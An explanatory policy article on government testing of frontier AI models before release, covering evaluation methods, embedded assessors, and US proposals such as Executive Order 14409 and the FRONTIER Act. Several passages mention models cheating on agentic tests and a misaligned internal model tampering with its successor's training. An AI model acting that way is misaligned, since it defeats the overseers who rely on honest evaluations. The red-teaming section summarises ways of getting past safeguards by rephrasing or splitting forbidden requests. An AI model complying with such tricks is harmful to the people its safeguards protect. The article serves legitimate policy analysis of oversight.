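# Government test-beds for frontier AI: proposals to require testing before release, who would pay, and the evidence on safety

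## What a government test-bed for frontier AI is

A government test-bed for frontier AI is a computing facility, with its own staff, tests and security, where officials can run one of the most capable AI models and find out what it can do. Under several recent proposals, a developer could not sell or release a model until testers in such a facility had examined it. The word "test-bed" is older than AI policy and fairly loose. *Creating an AI Testbed for Government* (Huang, 2022) describes a testbed as a facility where subject-matter experts rigorously evaluate one type of technology, a definition that would also cover a wind tunnel. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal measurement laboratory, also uses the word for a quite different kind of work. *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) reports on a scheme that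 compares how well AI models perform in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

Two government bodies already test frontier models before release, and both depend on the developers' consent. One is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, which works under voluntary agreements with developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after a September 2026 executive order directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

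The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a directorate of the British science department and dates from November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on goodwill.

### How developers make and run a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a very long series of arithmetic operations whose outcome depends on adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random. During training, the developer feeds the network text, the network guesses the next token (a fragment of a word), and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely. After trillions of tokens, the network predicts text well enough to write code and answer questions. The developer then trains it further by rewarding answers that people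 prefer and solutions that a computer can check, and also teaches it to refuse some requests.

A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per weight per token. For a model with a trillion weights and 20 trillion tokens of text, that gives

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP,

slightly above the 10^26 that some laws use to mark out a frontier model. (Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and for those only the active weights count.)

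A test-bed needs enough machines to run a frontier model, which is far fewer than it takes to train one. Training produces a file of weights. At two bytes per weight, a trillion-weight model takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Running the model, called inference, takes roughly two floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight per token. A test campaign that processed ten billion tokens would therefore take about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, one six-thousandth of what the model's training took.

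Anyone who has a model's weights can run it and can also retrain it to stop refusing requests. Most of the leading developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights, and no one can recall the copies afterwards. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier.

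Nobody can yet reliably read a model's abilities off its weights. To learn what it can do, testers have to run it.

### What testers do before release

Pre-release evaluation means testing a model's dangerous abilities and the safeguards around them before people outside the developer can use it. CAISI focuses on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

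The cheapest method is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Testers put each question to the model, often several times, and compare its share of right answers with that of earlier models or human specialists. One example is DualChem, which the data company Scale AI published in October 2026 in partnership with CAISI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it is meant to help government agencies judge a model's risk in chemistry. Other testers can easily repeat this kind of test, but it measures knowledge better than the ability to carry something out, and the score loses its meaning if the questions leak into the next model's training data. The Tony Blair Institute, a London policy institute, argued in 2023 that some evaluations would have to stay private for this reason.

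To see whether a model can carry out a task, testers let it work as an agent. They give it a goal, such as breaking into a simulated company network, and an isolated computer on which it can run a command, read the result and run another, sometimes for thousands of steps. A program or a human grader then checks how far it got. The score depends heavily on how many tokens the testers let the model use, which tools they give it and how many attempts they count, so a low score may reflect tight limits or a weak model. A model may also get a high score by cheating, a problem CAISI has discussed on its research blog.

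Measuring how much a model helps a person is harder. In an uplift study, one group attempts a task with the model and another attempts it without, and the difference in their results is the uplift. NIST is accepting public comments until February 2027 on its draft guidance for evaluating uplift.

Testers examine the safeguards separately. Commercial models are trained to refuse certain requests, and they usually also have filters that screen what users type and what the model answers. The company may also monitor accounts for suspicious use. Expert attackers, known as red teams, try to get past these safeguards. They rephrase a forbidden request, split it into harmless-looking pieces, or have software try thousands of variants until one works. They then report which attacks worked, how reliably, and how many hours of skilled effort each one took.

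Capability tests and red-teaming require different versions of the same model. If a model refuses every question about nerve agents, testers can't learn what someone who stole the model or got past its refusals could extract from it. Developers therefore frequently give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST. Red teams need the model as customers will use it, with its safeguards in place. A facility that received only the weights could not test filters that exist only on the developer's servers, which is a problem for any scheme that requires developers only to hand over the weights.

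### Research clouds, regulatory sandboxes and audits

A public research cloud is one of three arrangements that are easily mistaken for a test-bed. It lends computing power to scientists who could not otherwise afford it. The scientists decide what to run, and nobody at the facility judges the results. The cloud may use the same machines as a test-bed and may even be called one. Huang's memo pointed to the AI Testbed at Argonne National Laboratory as a model for a federal facility, but Argonne's testbed exists mainly to let researchers try out new kinds of AI chip.

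A regulatory sandbox relaxes certain rules for a limited trial, so that a firm can try a product on real customers while a regulator watches. Britain's financial regulator opened a well-known one in 2016. Such a sandbox may involve no government computers, and its effect on a company is nearly the opposite of a testing requirement's, since it removes steps on the way to market. Engineers also use "sandbox" to mean a closed-off computer in which a program can do no outside harm, and every test-bed has some of these.

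A conventional auditor reads a company's safety policy and test records, interviews its staff, and gives an opinion on whether the company did what it promised. This can expose a firm that skipped its own tests, but it is unlikely to uncover a dangerous ability that the firm's tests missed, because the auditor does not run the model. Running the model, however, cannot show how well the company guards the weights or whether its managers act on bad news, so a government could reasonably want both audits and model testing.

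### Four questions inside "mandatory testing"

The phrase "mandatory government testing" runs together four decisions that a legislature can take separately:

- Must the developer take part?
- Must the tests run on machines that the government controls?
- Must the model pass?
- Does the public pay?

In this hypothetical example, a developer wants to start selling a model called Osprey in March. Osprey can break into well-defended company networks, and competent testers would discover this. The following is what would happen to Osprey under four hypothetical schemes.

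| Scheme | Must take part? | Government machines? | Must pass? | Public pays? | What happens to Osprey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary institute | No | No | No | Yes | The developer grants officials remote access, hears their findings, and launches in March with whatever fixes it chooses |
| Compulsory examination | Yes | Yes | No | No | The developer delivers the weights, pays the bill and waits; once the tests are complete, Osprey goes on sale unchanged |
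| Inspectors on site | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Officials test Osprey on the developer's own servers and forbid the launch until its safeguards improve |
| Condition for state customers | Only to sell to government | Yes | Yes | No | The developer skips the tests and sells to everyone except the government |

The compulsory examination is a release condition, a rule that a model may not go on sale until a stated step is complete. It does not give officials blocking power, the legal authority to stop or reverse a release because of what the tests found. People who hear that a law "requires testing before release" may well assume that it includes both.

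Some of the answers depend on others. A pass mark means little if developers can skip the test without consequence, so a voluntary scheme with a pass mark must be able to exclude untested models from some market, such as government purchasing. Most other combinations are workable. For instance, voluntary tests can take place on government premises, and CAISI's agreements allow for testing in classified environments. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the Trump administration finalised cyber tests in August 2026. These are also voluntary, but this means only that developers don't have to take part, and the other design questions remain separate.

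Keeping the questions apart also helps in judging objections. The worry that spies could steal Osprey's weights from a government building is an objection to where testing happens, and on-site inspection would largely address it. The fear that a politician might hold up the product of a company that has fallen out of favour is an objection to the power to block a release. It applies much less to a compulsory examination with no pass mark, although an official could still drag out the tests.

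### Origins of the idea, 2022 to 2024

Huang's 2022 proposal covered AI that the government buys and uses on citizens, from software that identifies people eligible for benefits to a chatbot about student loans, and had little to do with frontier models. Huang worried that such systems would be brittle, and cited medical software for spotting a collapsed lung that was highly accurate at one clinical site but did worse at a second, where the patients were different. Under the plan, NIST would host the testbed. An agency would submit each model with information on its purpose, its makers and its training data, and a mixed team of specialists would choose the tests case by case. The outcome would be a "report card" with the results, the ways the model might malfunction, and advice on monitoring it in use, but the memo proposed no penalty for a bad one.

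In June 2023 the Tony Blair Institute proposed a British national laboratory under the placeholder name Sentinel, to "test, understand and control" advanced AI. I include it here with reservations, because much of it was a research programme that would also look for new and more interpretable kinds of algorithm. But the institute wanted Sentinel's safety work to focus on the most capable current models, and suggested that companies could pledge to hand over their code and model details, or that the law could require it if enough countries agreed. It also suggested requiring companies to have models above some capability threshold evaluated by Sentinel before supplying them to participating governments. That is close to the last scheme in the table, except that the institute did not say whether a model had to pass. The requirement would not have covered sales to the public. Britain set up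 UK AISI five months later without such a requirement.

A bipartisan group of senators introduced the U.S. Senate's *TEST AI Act of 2023* (2023) that October. The bill would have rewritten NIST's existing statutory duty to set up AI testbeds, bringing in the Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories. The sponsors argued in the Office of Senator Luján's *Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence (TEST AI) Act* that NIST knew about managing AI risk, while the Energy Department was the only agency with the computing and data to build and test advanced systems. Secrecy was also an argument for the pairing, at least implicitly. The bill provided for a classified testbed where necessary, with the spread of weapons of mass destruction as a particular concern, and judging whether a model's answer about a nuclear weapon is correct requires people with security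 clearances.

The 2023 text included language on federal oversight of commercial AI, but that language was gone by the time the Senate Commerce Committee reported the bill in December 2024. The reported version proposed a seven-year pilot focused primarily on systems that federal agencies used or were considering, which was roughly Huang's starting point. The bill stalled before a floor vote, CDO Magazine reported, and its supporters later reintroduced it. AGORA's *TEST AI Act of 2023* (2023), an entry in an archive of AI legislation, lists the original as defunct.

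The U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act*, which AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) dates to 10 July 2024 and also lists as defunct, came closer to frontier models. Its definition of "frontier AI" included any model with more than a trillion parameters (another word for weights), the size of the worked example above. The bill would have set up a programme to evaluate AI risks, in consultation with the National Security Agency and others. The list of abilities to examine went well beyond brittleness: helping with nuclear, chemical and biological threats, writing malware, deceiving a human operator, and acting autonomously against human intentions. But testing was a small part of a large research bill that mostly concerned building AI for the department's own missions, and the risk programme did not require companies to submit their models. US bills of 2025 and 2026 would add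 a legal bar on releasing untested models to the public, which all these plans lacked.

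## Deciding whether testing in a government facility is needed

A legal bar on releasing untested models would be a large imposition on developers, and a reader can accept part of the case for it while rejecting the rest. Written out as premises, the safety argument is:

1. Some frontier models can cause severe harm, or help people cause it.
2. Release is hard to reverse, above all when the developer publishes the weights.
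3. Developers have reasons to test too little or to report the results too kindly.
4. Governments hold relevant knowledge that developers lack, such as classified data on weapons and cyberattacks.
5. Some tests are dangerous enough to need a contained site.
6. Therefore a government should test these models, on machines it controls, before release.

### Some models can cause severe harm

The harm could come from misuse, such as when a person gets a model to help break into a hospital's network. It could also come from loss of control, when the model acts against its developer's intentions. CAISI's tests mostly concern misuse.

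Sceptics can point out that outsiders who know current models unusually well do not think the models are close to causing a catastrophe. METR is a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examines the danger from AI that automates AI research, and agrees with Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. Testing methods are also immature. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled ways to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. A government could therefore build an expensive laboratory without knowing which tests to run there.

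But METR also thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In addition, a facility that a legislature approves today will mostly test models that don't exist yet. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, so the size of the speed-up is uncertain.

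Cotra's criticism is about loss of control. Testers can measure hacking ability directly, so the premise holds up fairly well for misuse. For loss of control, it is a better argument for doing research than for requiring models to pass a test.

### Release is hard to reverse

Once a model's weights are published, the release is almost impossible to undo. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adds that removing the safeguards from such models often takes very little computation. Ball nevertheless thought in 2025 that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the added risk. A developer that keeps its weights can more easily reverse a release by withdrawing the model or tightening its filters, though it can't undo harm that users have already done.

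A release test also can only briefly delay when an ability becomes available. Ball expected any costly AI capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year, so stopping one model mostly gives people time to prepare.

A more damaging problem is that much of the risk arises before release, according to Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the attack that OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model used only by the company's own staff could tamper with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on things outside the model, such as whether the company monitors the model everywhere it runs. Even the best-equipped government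 laboratory would miss all this if it received only the finished weights.

Government oversight could start before a model is ready for release. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models roughly as the US Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft designs, lists unsanctioned deployment, including inside the company, among its main challenges. Under its scheme, a regulator would authorise large training runs before they began and monitor them as they went. That would narrow the gap left by testing only at release, but it would give the state a much larger role, and much of the work would take place at the developer's site. A release test is still useful against misuse, because most criminals can't use a model until the developer releases it.

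### Developers have reasons to test too little or report too kindly

A developer pays for its tests in money and lost weeks, while much of the benefit goes to other people. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, work through the economics for the organisations that produce benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They write a model's score as

s = q + ξ + ε/B,

where q is the model's true quality, ξ is systematic bias (from leaked questions, for example), ε is random error and B is the validity of the benchmark. Validity falls as models master the easier questions, so someone has to keep paying experts to write harder ones. Society does best at the level of spending I that maximises V(B) − C(I), the value of valid scores minus the cost. A private producer who captures only a share α of that value maximises αV(B) − C(I) instead, and stops spending sooner.

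A producer who captures only part of the value its spending creates can spend far less than the best level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that spending I million dollars creates 20√I million dollars of value. The best level of spending is then $100 million, but a producer who captures 30% of the value does best by spending $9 million. This argument is theoretical and assumes that producers capture only part of the value. It also supports public funding for tests, which a government could provide without running any tests itself.

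Anthropic provides a mild but well-documented case of favourable reporting. In August 2026 it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less sure. Its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speedup above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement wasn't false, and Anthropic itself gave METR the private version, but an ordinary reader couldn't have known that the two versions differed.

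Developers have reasons to be careful too, and sometimes they are. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's corporate structure, trial testimony revealed that the company's safety committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its requests for more data had held up other models. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified that there had been no pushback. But the public doesn't know when or why the committee intervened, and such a committee can act only on problems that somebody has found.

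Governments have conflicts of interest too. A government that wants a new model for its armed forces, or wants its own companies to stay ahead of foreign ones, has reasons to test leniently. The developers' conflict of interest is a good argument for independent testing, but it doesn't show that a government should do it.

### Governments hold knowledge that developers lack

The need for a government facility is clearest in testing for nuclear weapons knowledge. US law treats weapon design information as secret no matter who produces it, so a company can't just hire physicists to write an answer key for grading a model's responses. Intelligence agencies also know about unpublished software flaws and attack methods. The case is probably weaker for biology, since universities and companies hold much of the relevant expertise.

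On the other hand, the people who know how to get the most out of a frontier model mostly work for the companies. When OpenAI prepared to publish the weights of its gpt-oss models, it retrained them to be as dangerous as it could, to see what a malicious user might achieve. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company had outsiders review this work rather than repeat it, because few organisations outside the major labs had the necessary infrastructure and expertise. A government laboratory without such people might underestimate a model's dangerous abilities and wrongly conclude that it was safe.

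However, a test needs people who can get the model to answer a question about a warhead and people who can judge whether the answer is correct, and these are separate skills. Outsiders can also accomplish a fair amount with few people. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. If few outsiders have the infrastructure for the hardest tests, that is partly a reason to build more of it.

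Officials with security clearances could run tests that draw on secret knowledge at the developer's offices. They would need a secured machine with a copy of the model's weights, which could be kept in a locked room, because uncleared engineers might read questions typed into the company's ordinary servers.

### Dangerous tests need a contained site

Models under test often have their safeguards off, and developers' agents have sometimes acted on real websites during tests. The test site must therefore contain the model and keep out thieves. Small private evaluators may struggle with this. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key that let them run public models at its expense. In May attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an access point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive but called both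 incidents near-misses.

A government site would solve part of this problem, but a second copy of the weights would give thieves a second target. An AI agent also includes the software around the model, called the harness. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a warning from Irene Solaiman, the chief policy officer of Hugging Face, that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. An evaluator who tests the model alone may therefore misjudge the agent.

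A developer could send its harness along with the weights. A government could also write a security standard and let the developer build the room, but officials working there would depend on the developer for the schedule, machines and records. Solaiman also noted that repeating someone else's test may require access to the weights, which favours a tester with its own copy.

### How far the premises reach

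Someone independent should examine the most capable models before release if those models can do severe harm, release is hard to undo, and developers aren't neutral judges. An independent examination doesn't require government computers. *Certified Safe* would give a regulator the power to refuse approval, but it has the developer plan the experiments and the regulator check the results against its requirements.

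Requiring tests to run on government machines can be justified only by stronger versions of the claims about secret knowledge and containment: that officials can't use the knowledge safely on a developer's premises, and that nobody else can contain the tests as well. These claims are most plausible for nuclear weapons and the most serious cyberattacks, and least plausible for loss of control, where the developer holds most of the evidence.

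Testing before release also delays useful models, whoever does the testing. A model that helps criminals break into networks also helps defenders find the flaws first. The AI Security Institute found that open-weight models lag by four to seven months, which is very roughly the head start defenders get before attackers have an equivalent model without safeguards. A six-week test would use up between a fifth and a third of that head start. A government could reduce this problem by letting selected defenders use the model during the tests, but ordinary users would still wait, even for models that turn out to be harmless.

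Required testing could also protect established developers from competition, because they can pay for compliance staff and withstand weeks of delay more easily than new competitors can. *Certified Safe* argues that few models would be regulated, since training one already cost over $100 million in 2024. Ball replies, in effect, that as the frontier advances, a fixed threshold will come to cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. Raising the threshold over time would help, as would public funding of the tests. But even free tests take time, and a delay would hurt a start-up with one product more than a company with several.

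### Licensed private evaluators

A government could license private testing firms and require developers to hire one before release. The licence would have to change the contract terms that evaluators accept today. Under the terms OpenAI published in November 2025, outside testers signed non-disclosure agreements and needed the company's written approval to publish. Results from unreleased models counted as confidential. OpenAI offered to pay all its assessors regardless of the result, and some declined payment.

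A licensing law could replace those terms with a right to see the model and a duty to send the regulator the full results. The law would have to supply the details because, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), there are no standards yet for what evaluators inside a company should see or how they should report. Anthropic also acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, so the private sector may be able to hire testers faster than a government can.

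The weakness of private testing is that the developer picks the evaluator. A firm that finds too many problems may lose the next contract, whereas a government facility doesn't depend on developers for business. Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists can spot those who are too lenient with developers. Publishing would help with loss-of-control research but wouldn't work for a test that shows how to make a weapon. A private firm would also need government clearance to run the classified tests.

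### Certification in exchange for liability protection

Ball proposes a voluntary version in which the government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers. A certified developer would gain protection from tort liability (civil claims for damages) when customers misuse its models. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. They would oversee the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Ball prefers this to regulating models one by one, because developers now update their models' weights almost weekly and a rule written for a single finished model soon becomes outdated.

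A certifier with that remit could examine safety practices that a test of the finished weights would miss, and it could change its methods without new legislation. But a developer could decline to join. Protection from lawsuits is worth having only if the developer expects to lose them, and courts have settled little about who is liable when a customer misuses a model. A company that was careless about both safety and lawsuits could release its model untested, which a compulsory government test would prevent. Certifiers could also compete by being lenient, though Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this.

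Ball's plan isn't a complete substitute for government testing, and Ball doesn't present it as one. The paper's list of safeguards that a governance system might encourage includes giving models to the government for national security tests before deployment.

### Assessors inside the companies

Since September 2026, developers have begun to offer a third arrangement, in which outside assessors work inside the company. It builds on access that some developers had already given. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study of risks from agents used inside the companies, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

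Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire as its assessors. Three of the arrangements compare as follows.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
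| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, for six weeks |
| Access | Company laptops and internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk teams have | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and selected internal tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within set categories, and decides what falls within them | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
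| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports; findings from staff conversations need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | Transluce controls the text but can't publish results on internal-only models |

Anthropic's redaction categories include customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR may state publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise treats the right to explain the limits of Apollo's work as an essential part of its agreement. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI refused, and that a committee of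 the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. Transluce accepts no payment beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace.

METR will begin its work at OpenAI by studying misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for success. Goodfire will study what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares Goodfire's role to contract work. He welcomes the programme overall but finds it well short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

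Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to staff. Even Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

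Anthropic's terms are more generous, but because of redactions, readers of METR's earlier work at the company had to take much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions on trust. METR spent eleven weeks there, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and conducted around fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For its review of the risk report, METR had agreed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader allowance than the categories announced in October.

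Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, it has close social ties to the company, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The objection about authority seems the hardest to answer. Anthropic compares its assessors to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners.

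Embedded assessors can watch a model during training and ask its developers what worries them, which a facility that receives only the finished weights can't do. But they can't insist on access or stop a release, and they need clearance to bring in classified questions. A government could address much of this by giving its own officials a legal right to work inside the companies, though those officials would still need a secured machine for any classified test. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded assessors, including their funding, access and independence.

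## US proposals and practice, from voluntary access to a ban on untested release

In the United States, a developer can still release a frontier model that no official has tested. Proposals to change this differ in what they require before release, from publishing a safety report to joining a government testing programme. They also differ in whether anyone could stop a release after a bad result, and stricter requirements don't always come with that power. S. 2938, the bill with the strictest bar on releasing untested models, gives officials no power to act on what the tests find. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model, though it requires no government test.

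### CAISI's voluntary agreements

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first testing agreements with the Commerce Department in 2024. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed too, and CAISI renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's AI plans, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The agreements allow officials to evaluate models before and after release and to do related research.

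The developer still decides whether to release a model, and the public might never learn how the developer responded to what CAISI found. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every frontier company. The May signings narrowed the gap in coverage, although Meta was not among the five companies that Axios named.

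Companies have some reason to cooperate anyway. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (2026), a commentary from a Washington think tank, argues that voluntary testing would spare developers a public backlash and might prevent stricter rules. It also argues that existing law permits voluntary tests, while the president's authority to compel them is unclear. But if companies cooperate partly because they fear legislation, they could cooperate less whenever it looks unlikely.

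### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It sets out a more detailed voluntary procedure, but only for hacking ability.

The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", with the help of a classified benchmark. A developer can ask for a decision while its model is still in development. If the model is covered, the developer can give officials access to it for up to 30 days. The developer can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners" that will receive the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

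The 30 days fall before the release to trusted partners, so the public launch may come even later. A high score on the benchmark brings a model into the scheme, where selected defenders can get a head start on attackers. The score doesn't count against the model's release. The order doesn't specify whose computers the testers use.

The order also includes a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer covers only that section and does not change the government's other legal powers, such as export controls.

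The Congressional Research Service says the scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short. It also warns that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers.

The administration completed the detailed framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it. CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. By then a coalition of groups from the left and the right was calling for its release. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, wrote that the preview had largely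 left out open-source developers.

Leaks would spoil the benchmark questions, but that doesn't justify keeping the procedure secret. A small developer will struggle to use the scheme if it can't find out how to enter or what officials do with the results.

### The Great American AI Act draft

California, New York and Illinois have gone further than the federal government by passing binding laws on frontier AI. These laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and don't require government testing before release. Much of the debate in Congress is about whether a federal law should replace them.

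One proposal was the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Trahan's office, large developers would have to publish a safety framework and hire an independent verification organisation, a private auditor licensed by CAISI. The auditor would check whether the company followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough, then report to CAISI.

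A developer would also have to publish a report on each new frontier model, before or at release, including the developer's own risk assessment. No outsider would have to test the model first. Developers who broke these rules could be fined, and federal or state attorneys general could ask a court for an injunction. A court might therefore delay the release of Osprey, the hypothetical model that can break into company networks, if its developer had not published the required report, but Osprey's hacking ability alone would not be a violation.

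Under the draft, the Energy Department and NIST would also run an "AI Testbed Program". National laboratories, other agencies and companies would work together on automated evaluations, look for security flaws and hold hackathons. The summary mentions no link between the programme and release, so a company could ignore it and still sell its models.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan developed the frontier part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on 23 July with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. The bill keeps the private auditors but adds an emergency power to stop a model. A new under secretary of commerce, rather than CAISI, would license the auditors.

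The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to have a licensed auditor assess them continuously and report at least every six months. The auditor would send each report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The developer would then have 14 days to tell the auditor how it planned to fix any problems.

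The auditor judges whether the company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. It doesn't give a formula, but a natural reading is

p_b × B > p_c × C,

where B is the size of the benefits, C is the size of the catastrophe, and p_b and p_c are their probabilities. With invented numbers, a model certain to bring $100 billion in benefits would pass even if it had a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage, because the expected damage is only $50 billion. Many people would call that reckless. An auditor could argue for giving disasters extra weight, but the text doesn't require it.

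Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the developer makes the first cost-benefit decision despite its strong incentive to release. The auditor's reports are a check on this, but they are timed by the calendar rather than by launches. If the auditor reports in January, Osprey can launch in March before any outsider has tested it. The under secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, but would first have to know that one was needed.

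Auditors would have mixed incentives. They would be immune from most lawsuits over disasters caused by models they had assessed. But an auditor would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This rule would give auditors a reason to report problems even though the developer is their client.

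The commerce secretary has an emergency power to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or use inside the company after finding in writing that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An auditor who discovers such a risk must refer it within 72 hours. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), a provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and the secretary needs a new finding to renew the final order. The developer can contest the order, and breaking it could cost up to $10 million a day.

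The secretary could use this power on a dangerous model even if the company never releases it and the government hasn't tested it. The secretary must prepare a technical assessment only if the department has already published relevant methods. If it hasn't, the secretary could act on an auditor's warning or an intelligence report.

It is uncertain whether the power would cover Osprey. The harm must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Help with a cyber weapon counts if the help isn't publicly available. The bill excludes information available elsewhere, but only from "a source other than a foundation model", so Osprey's developer couldn't easily defend the model by pointing to a rival that gives the same answers. The hardest part would be showing that the risk was imminent, a term the bill defines only as "present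 or impending".

Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. The June draft had worried Purser, who welcomed the bill's stronger auditing provisions and narrower limits on state law. The statement appeared in the sponsors' own publicity, so it is not evidence of wider opinion.

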